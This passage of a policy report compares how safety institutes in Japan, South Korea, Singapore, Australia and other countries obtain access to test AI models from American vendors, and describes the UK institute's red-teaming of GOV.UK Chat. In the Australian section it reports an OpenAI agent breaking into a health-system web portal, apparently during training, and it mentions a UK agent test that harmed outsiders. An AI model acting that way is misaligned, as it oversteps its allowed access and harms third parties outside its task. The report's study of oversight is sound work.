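The memorandum with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) summarises it as an agreement to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity. The parties will exchange views on safety in particular industries, share knowledge of evaluation methods and continue their discussions. This is looser than the Anthropic text, which at least sets up an exchange. The new element is cybersecurity, which had become urgent in Japan that spring because of Mythos.

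Neither summary mentions a right to publish results or access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Both companies had already agreed to more in the United States, where their 2024 memoranda covered access to major new models before and after release. The Japanese institute may not have asked for the same, since it had not yet built an environment for testing such models. A company also has little reason to risk a leak by giving an unreleased model to an institute that is not ready to test it.

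Japan's Cabinet Office proposed in *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (April 2026), a discussion paper on revising the national AI plan, that the institute evaluate new products from the companies that had signed memoranda with it. The institute would start with language models, then move on to agents and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The proposal does not specify whether the institute would receive these products before customers do. The companies would also have to agree, because nothing in the two summaries obliges them to submit a product.

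### Guides and a test tool

So far the Japan AI Safety Institute has mainly produced guidance for businesses. Its March 2026 status report lists guides to evaluating an AI system, attacking it to find weaknesses, managing the quality of its data and responding when it causes harm. The institute tried the attack guide's method on a prototype system and attached the detailed procedure so that companies can follow it. It has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems and a handbook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer.

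In September 2025 the institute turned its guides into an open-source tool that checks an AI product under ten headings, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and data quality. Some checks are automated, and for these the institute planned to reuse existing software such as Inspect, the UK institute's framework. Others are questions a person has to answer, such as whether the developer tracks where its data came from.

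The ten headings apply to a finished system built around a language model, so the tool suits a ministry's chatbot better than the UK institute's tests of hacking or weapons knowledge would. A ministry could use it to check for biased answers or leaks of personal data.

The tool still has clear weaknesses. A task force of companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft, tried it out, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) sets out their complaints. The tool came with too few ready-made datasets for different uses, and it needed to cover Japanese concerns such as public morality and risks related to age. The companies had no agreed threshold for deciding whether a system was safe enough. They also wanted the institute to consider:

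- attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation
- new tests whenever a vendor updates the underlying model
- several AI graders instead of one, because a single grader may be biased
- inspection of a model's internals, though the task force expected this to be difficult and expensive.

If a company runs the tool once before launch and does not test again after updates, the result could apply only to a version it no longer offers.

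The institute has taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, and reports on two of these came out in July 2025. But neither the status report nor the institute's overview of July 2026 lists a test that the institute ran on its own on a named vendor's model. *JAI-Trust* (2026), the slides for a talk that the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, gave in May 2026, lists the institute's evaluation work up to then: a comparison of Japanese and American documents on AI risk, the guide to evaluation and the test tool. These help other people evaluate AI, but a ministry can't learn from them how Claude or a GPT model behaves.

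A lack of early access cannot fully explain the gap. Anyone can buy access to a released model or, with the right hardware, run an open-weight one. The UK institute's first technical results, in 2024, came from models that were already public, and the Japanese institute could have started the same way. It may have run such tests without publishing them. But its priorities were also different, at least until recently. According to one working group contribution included in the Japanese Cabinet Office's April paper, the institute had put most of its effort over two years into the worries of businesses adopting AI.

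### What holds the Japanese institute back

The institute acknowledges that it has only about 30 staff and must compete for specialists, who are scarce in Japan. It says restrictions on how it can treat civil servants, which presumably include limits on pay, make recruitment harder. One contributor to the government's working group noted that even companies lose the AI staff they train to better-paying rivals, and argued that Japan needs a proper career path for people who work on trustworthy AI.

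The Japan AI Safety Institute's structure is a separate problem. A council of the many ministries involved reviews government policy, and a steering committee under the director reviews projects. The institute calls this system "multi-layered, making it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". Its members also have different information rules, which would be a particular handicap in pre-release testing, where a company might allow less than a week and insist on knowing exactly who can see its model.

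The breadth of the Japan AI Safety Institute's work also takes staff away from testing. The institute describes itself as a technical team, but says its users absorb advice more easily when it also covers how to use AI. In March 2026 its staff worked in six teams, none with "evaluation" in its name. By July the institute's overview listed only three teams, one of them for evaluation and research. The overview also lists Murakami's other current post, as group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

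One advantage of involving many ministries is that Japan's institute has a formal link to departments that might use a vendor's model, since the Digital Agency, the health ministry and the defence ministry are all members. The UK institute is part of one department and has to build such links itself. If the Japanese institute found a fault in a model, it could in principle reach the officials who run the affected service through its council.

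### The plan to test models in-house

On 19 December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, the same size as the British one, and to bring in staff from every ministry, from industry and from universities. Four days later the Cabinet approved Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which set a nearer-term target of "immediately" doubling the institute's staff, also with the UK institute as the benchmark for size. Under the plan, the institute must also carry out technical evaluations of AI models, so that the government can use the results to understand risks and act on them.

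Five months later, Murakami said the expansion from 30 to 60 people was still planned and that the institute was working towards doing its own AI evaluations, as the UK institute does. Sixty people would roughly match the American institute's headcount in March 2026.

The slides also set out how Murakami thinks Japan's approach should differ from others. In this account, the British and American governments build their own ability to evaluate models, and the EU relies on its AI law and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely more on open-source tools and researchers. In Japan, companies and the government would develop safety benchmarks together, and the government would use them to run its own evaluations and guide policy.

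Building benchmarks with businesses could save a small institute much work, and companies know how people in their industry use AI. The danger is that firms help write tests that they or their suppliers will later have to pass. These benchmarks are also likely to cover reliability and bias better than national security dangers, since a hospital or robot maker has little experience of judging whether a model can plan a cyber-attack.

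The April discussion paper gave the institute the more demanding task of assessing whether someone could use a new AI model to cause serious harm. The institute would build the environment for these assessments with the technology agency that houses it and a national communications research institute. Members of the working group disagreed over how broad its role should be. One doubted whether national security belonged in its remit and thought it should provide technical support. Another wanted the institute to bring together the work for citizens, businesses and government, because separate bodies would not have enough specialists.

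Mythos pushed the government towards the wider role. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that officials had such models in mind when they released a draft revision of the plan on 19 June, only six months after the first version. The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

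A late draft of Japan's AI basic plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, calls on the country's institute to evaluate high-performance AI actively in order to prevent events that threaten national security. The institute would also gather information on and assess models' cyber abilities. The government would hire more technical specialists and create a process for using evaluation results to change rules, guidelines and ministries' practice. Britain is weaker on this last point, as it has no visible process for using its institute's findings in government purchasing.

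The draft's passages on the institute do not explain how it would obtain models before release. They also set no staff target, although the December plan had one. More staff would help the institute get access, because companies are more willing to share a model with testers who can find faults worth fixing. The UK government attributes its early access to its institute's reputation. The Japanese institute has taken part in joint tests but has apparently not published its own test of a named vendor's model. Since 2026, it may also need the US government's consent, as well as the company's, to get early access.

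### Early use of Claude Mythos

Japan's government wanted access to Mythos soon after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. On 12 May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access. Katayama announced this on 22 May and said it would happen within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). On the same day Japan's financial regulator told banks and other institutions that their top managers should treat such models as a company-wide matter, and that the institutions should be ready to shut down their own systems if other protection failed.

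The promised access came on time, on 2 June, when Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Katayama confirmed that these included the Japanese government and several financial institutions (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)), and was "very grateful" to be able to use the model to prepare for threats to the financial industry.

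The National Cybersecurity Office took charge of the preparations and was to work with companies to repair software. The government counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water, but did not disclose whether any company outside finance had received access. According to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, urged the government to extend the protection to the other sectors. OpenAI had also signalled that it would supply Japan with a comparable model.

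The US export ban cut off foreign users, including allied governments, ten days after Anthropic's announcement. No Japanese ministry appears to have said publicly what it found using Mythos before the ban, or when it regained access. The episode is therefore good evidence that Japan could obtain a restricted model, though it gives little indication of what Japan gained from it.

Japan received Mythos as a user, under trusted access. This access could help a bank fix its own software, but it would not show how often Mythos would complete an attack on a whole network, how easily someone could break its safeguards, or whether it would attack a third party to finish a task. The public accounts of Japan's access do not mention a version without safeguards or any role for Japan's safety institute.

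The two kinds of work could support each other. The National Cybersecurity Office is a member of the Japanese institute, so its staff could report unusual behaviour they noticed while using Mythos. These reports would be useful but limited to what users happened to see. Murakami drew a similar distinction in slides from May, before the access began, using Mythos as an example of why governments need practical tests of models' ability to attack. Murakami also noted that the UK institute was already testing various models.

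### The request for vulnerability data

On 6 November, Japan's government responded to a wave of cyber-attacks in the autumn by announcing an emergency package that included AI and cyber rescue teams (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). It also planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities (iTnews, *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*).

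Such data could be more useful to a power company than the model itself. If an AI company has already found a flaw in widely used software, Japanese engineers could start fixing it without having to find it first. But the data would describe flaws in the software, so even if the companies agreed to share it, Japan's institute would learn little about the model's safeguards or conduct.

That month Google also offered Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a model with enhanced cyber abilities, and to CodeMender, which helps find and repair flaws in code. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes both as part of a wider security programme. Like the Mythos arrangement, this is trusted access. By then Japan was receiving restricted models from more than one company,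 which reduces the harm if one supplier or its government withdraws access.

Japan may soon go beyond asking AI providers to cooperate. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that on 27 November a government panel outlined changes to the AI law that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyber-attacks.

### South Korea's agreement with Anthropic

South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic in June 2026, a day after the company opened its South Korean office. DigitalToday reports that the memorandum covers AI safety and cybersecurity. It grew out of a February meeting between the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and Dario Amodei at the AI summit in India.

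The safety half is more specific than either Japanese memorandum. The ministry said it would assess the safety of AI models and the risks of misuse in a Korean-language context. It would also strengthen cooperation on red-team tests of autonomous agents, in which testers try to make an agent do something harmful. The Korean institute and Anthropic agreed to work together on safety evaluations of models and agents.

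Testing in Korean could reveal faults that English tests miss. A tester who knows the language can try slang, indirect phrasing and forms of politeness that a translated test would leave out. Anthropic would also benefit, since it sells its models in South Korea but has only just opened an office there. The Korean institute can therefore offer testing that the larger British and American institutes cannot easily supply.

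Agents need a separate test because they take actions as well as answer questions. An agent that misunderstands a Korean instruction may delete a file or send a payment, not just give a bad reply. The UK institute's experience in July 2026, a month after the Korean signing, showed that even testing an agent can harm outsiders if the test environment is poorly isolated. The Korean institute would have to isolate its own environment properly before it could safely run demanding tests.

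| Agreement | Signed for the government by | Terms on evaluation | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan with Anthropic, October 2025 | The institute | Exchange of information and best practices on methods | No mention in the institute's summary |
| Japan with OpenAI, May 2026 | The institute | Exchange of views on methods and benchmarks | No mention in the institute's summary |
| South Korea with Anthropic, June 2026 | The science ministry | Cooperation on safety evaluations of models and agents, including in Korean | No mention in the ministry's announcement, as reported |

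The Korean ministry did not say whether the evaluations would cover Anthropic's unreleased models, or whether the institute would receive anything beyond the product that customers use. "Cooperate" in the terms could mean that Korean staff run the tests, or that Anthropic runs them and discusses the results. DigitalToday's account describes future joint work and mentions no completed test of a Claude model, so the memorandum is evidence only of a plan for testing.

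The cybersecurity half of the agreement resembles what Japan was seeking. The parties agreed to cooperate on finding vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector, and to share expertise and information about threats. This half could produce benefits sooner because banks can use the information immediately. It could also occupy the few specialists who would otherwise test models.

South Korea had already arranged cooperation with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google DeepMind, and the ministry counts Anthropic as the fourth global company to cooperate in this way. The companies supply different things, so cooperation with OpenAI or Nvidia does not by itself mean that the Korean institute can test their models. The ministry also has strong commercial reasons for these deals. Lee Do-gyu, a senior ministry official, said the next two to three years would decide who leads the global AI market and called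 cooperation with Anthropic a driving force for Korean innovation. A ministry that wants a company's investment may hesitate to press it for an unreleased model or to publish an awkward result.

### Models built at home

The South Korean government has more leverage over developers in its project for home-grown foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt for many uses, because it funds them and can set conditions before it pays. For example, it could require a developer to give the Korean institute each new version before release, along with a version without safeguards. It could also require the developer to fix serious faults before the next payment, and reserve the right to publish the test results.

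Anthropic and OpenAI's published agreements with Britain contain no such terms, and neither do the Japanese summaries. A Korean developer would find them harder to refuse if it needed the state's money and computing power. The institute could also ask for deeper access, because if the model's parameters are in South Korea and belong to a Korean company, testers could inspect the model's internals or train it further without sending a trade secret abroad. The United States would have no obvious way to stop them, because South Korea would be both the developer's home country and the host country.

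Funding creates a conflict of interest, though. A government that has spent public money on a national model will want it to succeed, and a bad test result would embarrass the ministry as well as the developer. The institute would be better protected if the funding conditions specified in advance which tests it would run and when it would publish the results. Otherwise a ministry could quietly drop an awkward test, as a private company could.

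Testing a Korean model also cannot replace testing a foreign one. It would give the institute practice and might produce Korean-language tests that work on any model, but the results would not show how Claude behaves in a Korean bank. The most dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the leading American models, which the institute can test before release only if the company, and perhaps its government, agrees.

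Japan could use its own spending in a similar way. The late draft of its second AI plan supports Japanese foundation models and proposes using more of them in Gennai, the government's AI service for about 180,000 officials. The government could require the institute to test any model, Japanese or foreign, before a vendor supplies it to Gennai. The draft's passages on Gennai call for proper procurement and safe use but don't require such tests.

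## What happens in Singapore, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and other host countries?

Singapore and Australia both have a safety institute and agreements with American AI companies, but no known agreement lets either institute test a model before release. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data centre, and OpenAI itself reviews the models that will run there. Several host governments have trusted access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence. Some institutes share methods and findings with the UK institute, which partly makes up for what they lack.

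| Host country | What vendors supply | Safety institute | Testing access under vendor agreements | Public work on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Claude Code for government programmers; an OpenAI applied AI lab | Yes, at a university | Technical exchanges with Anthropic; no priority access to unreleased models | Joint test report with Japan; government kit for testing AI agents |
| Australia | Planned computing campus with OpenAI in Sydney; Claude credits for research institutes | Yes, in the industry department | Technical exchanges with Anthropic and Microsoft; no terms on access to models | Contributions to the international network's joint tests |
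| United Arab Emirates | Data centre in Abu Dhabi; ChatGPT nationwide | Not a member of the institutes' network | None in OpenAI's announcement | No local test mentioned in OpenAI's announcement |
| Canada | Trusted access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence | Yes, led from the industry department | None in OpenAI's description | Research with Australia on deepfakes and other synthetic content |

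### Singapore

The Singapore institute is based in the Digital Trust Centre, a research unit at Nanyang Technological University. It works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency, and the digital ministry (MDDI) signs the agreements with vendors. *Red warning light*, an article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, puts the institute's budget at about A$11 million (Australian dollars) a year. The UK institute received about A$460 million in the 2025 spending review. Even with access to every model, the Singapore institute could hardly repeat the British testing programme on that budget.

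Anthropic signed a memorandum with the ministry on 14 October 2026, the day it opened its Singapore office. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company pledged to hold technical exchanges with the government to evaluate the company's models for safety and security. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers incident response.

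At the opening, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann gave a good argument for testing early. He said that working with safety institutes is important because, when Anthropic trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". But on the same day Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models. Organisations there can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, as organisations anywhere can, but that is a way to use a model, not to test it before release. Sellitto's answer is much plainer than anything the British or Japanese governments have said about the access they receive.

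Singapore had more to offer Anthropic than most host countries. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, use Claude Code to build and maintain digital services. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026. If these ties did not get Singapore early access, a smaller country is unlikely to get it just by buying more. The investment gives the Singaporean state a financial interest in a company whose models its safety institute may have to criticise.

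In May 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information and committed more than S$300 million to the OpenAI for Singapore programme, which is centred on an applied AI lab. The aims the ministry gives are applied innovation, training people and making AI available to citizens, businesses and the public sector, and they do not include testing OpenAI's models.

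The agreement with Microsoft comes closest to addressing the problem of access. TechNode Global reports that IMDA, the institute and Microsoft plan to explore how governments and infrastructure operators can "responsibly structure access to frontier AI models" for uses such as safety testing, and to write a white paper on it. They also plan to work on the safety of models in several languages. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, links the agreement to concern about Claude Mythos Preview. A good framework could spare each institute from negotiating access terms from scratch. However, Microsoft cannot grant access to another company's unreleased model, so Anthropic or OpenAI would still have to accept the framework.

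The two sides signed on 12 June, the same day that the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. When a member of parliament asked in July how Singapore would secure its access, MDDI (2026) replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect that access. The ministry argued that only a small share of uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, need the most advanced models, and said that Singapore would keep partnerships with several providers. This is a sensible way to keep services running, but it helps less with testing, because a government that switches between vendors gives its institute more models to examine on the same small budget.

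Singapore has put much of its effort into helping others test finished products. On 14 October the government launched a starter kit for testing AI agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reaches and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, planned to accredit private firms that try to jailbreak AI products before their owners put them into use. The scheme covers public services, health care, finance and hiring, according to the country's economic development agency (EDB, 2026). An earlier pilot paired testing firms with companies that were already using generative AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. In late 2024 IMDA ran a public red-teaming challenge in which participants from several Asian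 countries tried to get language models to give culturally biased answers.

None of this requires access to a vendor's unreleased model. GovTech could use the starter kit on its own Claude Code set-up now, and might learn more about the risk to Singapore's digital services than it would from a British report on the same model.

### Australia

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in the National AI Plan of December 2025 and was still setting it up in May 2026. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It says one of its three goals is to "analyse and test new AI models and applications". It works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Australia had taken part in several of the international network's joint tests before it had an institute.

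Australia's agreement with Anthropic dates from 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) mentions the country's AI safety institute in one line, which provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" that promote a shared understanding of capabilities and risks. The parties do not mention access to models, and they state that the memorandum is not intended to have legal effect.

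Anthropic described the same deal more generously in its announcement, saying it would share findings on its models' capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations", a phrase missing from the signed text. It compared the deal with its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments. This is weak evidence that Australia will get early access, because Anthropic did not say which of the three countries receives models early, and the Japanese institute's summary of its memorandum covers only an exchange of methods.

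Officials seem to have regarded the memorandum as a starting point. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing for ministers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released, says the memorandum would work like a "head agreement". Departments could then negotiate detailed arrangements with Anthropic, for instance on AI safety. The briefing lists investment first under "what we want". For a technical discussion with the company on safety, officials set aside 15 minutes for evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring together. That is enough time for Anthropic to explain how it tests its models, but far too little to settle the terms for anyone else to test them.

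Microsoft's memorandum with Australia, signed three weeks after Anthropic's, is more detailed but also has no legal effect. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company agrees to exchanges on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. It also intends to work with the institute on emotional dependence on companion chatbots and overreliance on AI. The institute could study these problems without early access, since the harm comes from products already on sale.

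OpenAI supplies Australia mainly through business partners. It plans a large computing campus in Sydney with the data-centre company NEXTDC, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI announces raft of partnerships with Australian companies*. It has also signed a memorandum with the South Australian government, according to Godde's *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*.

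In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal linked to Australia's health system. The public learned of it only in September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises the early advice that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister on 12 October. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies. It also recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

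Unlike the memoranda, the second recommendation would use the data centres as leverage. A company that wants Australian land and power for training would first have to show its models to an Australian agency. But the condition would not cover a model trained in Texas and sold to an Australian ministry, and in the spring officials noted that Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States. The committee also named the security agencies as the ones to receive access to the models, so the safety institute might still depend on them for its own access.

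The breach shows a limit of pre-release testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that staff could now stop a training run if the model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. This suggests the agent was still in training when it got into the portal. An outside institute usually receives a model when it is nearly finished, so even one with excellent access would have tested it too late to prevent the breach. Experts inside the company might have noticed sooner.

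In November the Australian government announced a new AI regulator and security obligations for developers. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the planned requirements include third-party evaluation of models. Until the requirements take effect, the institute's access to American models depends on memoranda that commit the companies to conversations.

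### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's partnership with OpenAI, from May 2025, was the first under OpenAI for Countries and is among the largest. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The company expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The partners include the Emirati AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE is to make ChatGPT available nationwide, use OpenAI's tools in government, health care, education and other sectors, and invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

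That puts a foreign company's models in a national data centre and in public services at the same time. In a short paper on its approach to security, also from May 2025, OpenAI wrote that each deployment of a new model "will undergo risk evaluation" and that some advanced models may pose risks that make them unsuitable for "certain deployment environments". The paper refers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging whether a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI therefore reviews its own models, under rules that it wrote and can change.

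OpenAI said it was also "proactively engaging" with US government agencies, including those in charge of export controls, to make sure the partnerships meet security and compliance standards. It did not say that these agencies test each model, but they can influence what the company sends abroad. The paper describes no role in the review for any body in the host country.

Much of the review seems to concern whether a place is secure enough for a model. The paper deals at length with theft, insiders, hardware and physical protection. A model could pass the review on all of these and still give poor medical advice in Arabic. It could also fail for a reason unrelated to its behaviour towards the public. People in Abu Dhabi might then get an older model than Americans do, and no local body would be able to check whether the judgement was fair.

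OpenAI also does not let any person or organisation access its information systems, intellectual property or models without its "direct approval". The rule makes sense as protection against theft, but it would apply equally to a government tester who wanted to inspect the internals of a model hosted in the tester's own country. Without that approval, local testers could only question ChatGPT as ordinary users.

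The UAE arguably had more to bargain with than any other host country, because it offered land, power and money for sites in America. OpenAI's announcement mentions no testing in return. Emirati negotiators may have obtained testing terms privately, or may not have asked for any.

### OpenAI's trusted access for governments

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (8 July 2026) lists the governments and institutions with which the company had set up "Trusted Access for Cyber" partnerships during the previous month: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, as well as EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Singapore and the UAE are not on the list, although both have large agreements with OpenAI, so sovereign partnerships and trusted access are evidently decided separately.

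OpenAI described its relationship with Britain differently, as a partnership "around cyber, testing and evaluation". The announcement does not mention testing in connection with any other government. The wording fits the record of the UK institute, which had by then spent months working on OpenAI's safeguards.

A government on the list can learn how well the model finds flaws in software that its own engineers know. If the model finds serious flaws quickly, officials have good reason to think that an attacker with a similar model could do the same, and they can decide which systems to repair first. This gives the government evidence about one dangerous ability from its own networks, which an outside test would not reach.

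As with Japan's early use of Mythos, this work reveals little about the model's safeguards or conduct. Trusted users may also have different settings from the public, in which case a cyber agency's experience would not show which safeguards apply to the chatbot that the country's citizens use.

Australia's experience also shows that trusted access has little to do with a vendor's own accidents. The country joined the programme within weeks of the break-in at its health portal. OpenAI's announcement describes the partnerships as cyber defence work and does not mention reporting incidents that the company's own models cause. At the October inquiry, Kwon said that OpenAI would support an Australian law requiring such reports.

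The company has a comparable arrangement for biology. In June it widened access to GPT-Rosalind for selected American and allied public health and biodefence bodies. As in the other arrangement, the partners are users of the model rather than testers.

### Can an institute rely on another country's tests?

The easiest way for a small institute to make up for missing access is to learn from an institute that has it. Australia signed a memorandum with the UK on 25 May 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing information on new capabilities and risks, sharing good practice in testing, and joint research. The two institutes will also track how AI could aid cyber-attacks and defence against them, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security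 risks* (2026). Singapore has had a similar agreement with the UK since November 2024, which includes developing test frameworks together, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance*.

Pooling test results works well for questions that have the same answer everywhere. If the UK institute finds that a model can take over a simulated company network, the Australian institute gains little by spending weeks on the same exercise. Canada's institute has about A$50 million over five years, and neither it nor Singapore's could afford to repeat all of this work. They would do better to spend their money testing models on their own languages, laws and public services.

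Confidentiality is a serious obstacle to sharing test findings. The UK institute tests unreleased models under agreements with the developers, which may well restrict what it can pass on. Governments also have their own secrets. Australia and Canada agreed in March to exchange information on AI risks, tools and evaluations, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) states that it does not authorise the sharing of security-classified information. Findings about weapons are among the most likely to be classified, and they are also the findings a small institute is least able to produce for itself. The two countries can make separate arrangements for exchanging information, so the obstacle is not permanent.

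A country that relies on British tests also depends on Washington, because Britain does. If Britain, Australia and Singapore all get their access from one source, the White House can cut off all three with a single request. Separate access for each country would be harder to cut off quietly, although the June export ban shows that the US government can also cut off all of them at once.

An institute that only reads other people's results has trouble judging them. Its staff may not know how long the testers had, which safeguards were off, or whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly built task. In 2026, the UK institute found that several of its own tasks were faulty. Staff who have run similar tests, even on open-weight models, would know which questions to ask.

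Australia could therefore rely on the British results for what a general model can do and use its own testers to examine the systems Australians use. Those testers would need access from Australian ministries and their suppliers, which the UK institute cannot provide.

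## Has any institute tested the national version of a model?

The UK institute has tested at least one national version. It helped attack GOV.UK Chat, a public chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude, before the British government launched it in 2026. The institute does not appear to have published a report on the test, and the government has described the outcome in a single sentence. Institutes have also jointly tested general models in many languages. Those tests give a rough idea of how a national version might fail, but they leave out the instructions, documents and filters that make it a national version.

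### The test of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government business in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it, with engineering advice from Anthropic. The science department (DSIT) explains how it works in an October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*. When someone asks a question, the software searches about 100,000 pages of government guidance and passes the most relevant passages to Claude, which has instructions to answer only from them. Claude also sorts incoming questions by type and helps check the answers. GDS used Claude Sonnet 4 and did not train it further.

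The institute was involved early, by the month of the chatbot's first large pilot. In a post that month, *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote that it was working with the institute and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools, to stay ahead of common attacks. GDS's own staff had already jailbroken the chatbot. The post came three months before the government signed its memorandum with Anthropic, when the chatbot apparently still ran on OpenAI's models.

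The later work was closer to a real test. The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes red teaming with the institute and the Incubator to "stress-test safety and resilience". The red teams also advised on two layers of filters that GDS built around Claude. One blocks inappropriate questions before Claude answers them, and the other checks each answer before the user sees it. GDS quietly opened the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. The safety checks with the institute came before the release, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

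According to the transparency record, the institute's jailbreaking assessments and a separate IT security check both "highlighted the overall resilience" of the chatbot, but the testers warned that nobody could guarantee that every attack would fail. The government has not published how many attacks the institute tried, how long it had, which languages it used or whether it could read Claude's instructions, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the institute's testing was.

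It is also unclear which version the institute tested. The record dates from October 2025, five months before the release, and GDS designed the system so it could switch to newer models as they came out. People using the chatbot in December 2026 may well be talking to a different Claude model from the one the institute attacked. GDS has not publicly committed to having the institute test again when it changes the model.

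The institute seems to have tested only for misuse. The Government Digital Service (GDS) measured accuracy itself, using subject experts and automated tools. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, so many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones. Still, an incomplete answer about a benefit may lead someone to miss a deadline or a payment.

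GDS is well placed to do this part because it can call on officials who know the rules. However, this means the team that built the chatbot also marks its answers. The July 2026 reorganisation put the institute and GDS in different departments, which may also make joint tests harder to arrange.

### The assistant for jobseekers

GOV.UK Chat is easy to confuse with a second GOV.UK assistant. According to AI News' *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* (2026), the government chose Anthropic on 27 January 2026 to build and pilot an assistant that can guide people through a process as well as answer questions. It will serve jobseekers first, giving them career advice, helping them find training and remembering earlier conversations.

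In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it works with the UK institute "to test and evaluate our models" and that this work informs how it deploys Claude in the public sector. That describes tests of the general model. Neither the company nor the government appears to have announced that the institute has tested the jobseeker assistant, or to have announced any results from the pilot.

The earlier test of GOV.UK Chat would be limited evidence about this assistant, because GOV.UK Chat summarises published guidance and tries to avoid giving advice, while the new assistant is supposed to give personalised advice. It might, for example, recommend a course that would make a carer lose a benefit. A jailbreaking test would not find that fault, because the carer isn't trying to get around the assistant's safeguards.

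### How a national version differs from the general model

A vendor or government can change a model for national use by giving it new instructions, training it further, connecting it to data and tools, or hosting it locally. Each change affects different test results. GOV.UK Chat has new instructions, a connection to government guidance and its own hosting arrangements, but no further training.

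**Local instructions** are the lightest change. The vendor or the ministry adds text before each conversation telling the model which laws, customs or school curriculum to follow. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's rules for localised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI was piloting one for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods. A localised version may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The same applies to information that OpenAI adds. Some limits apply everywhere, including bans on helping with mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction.

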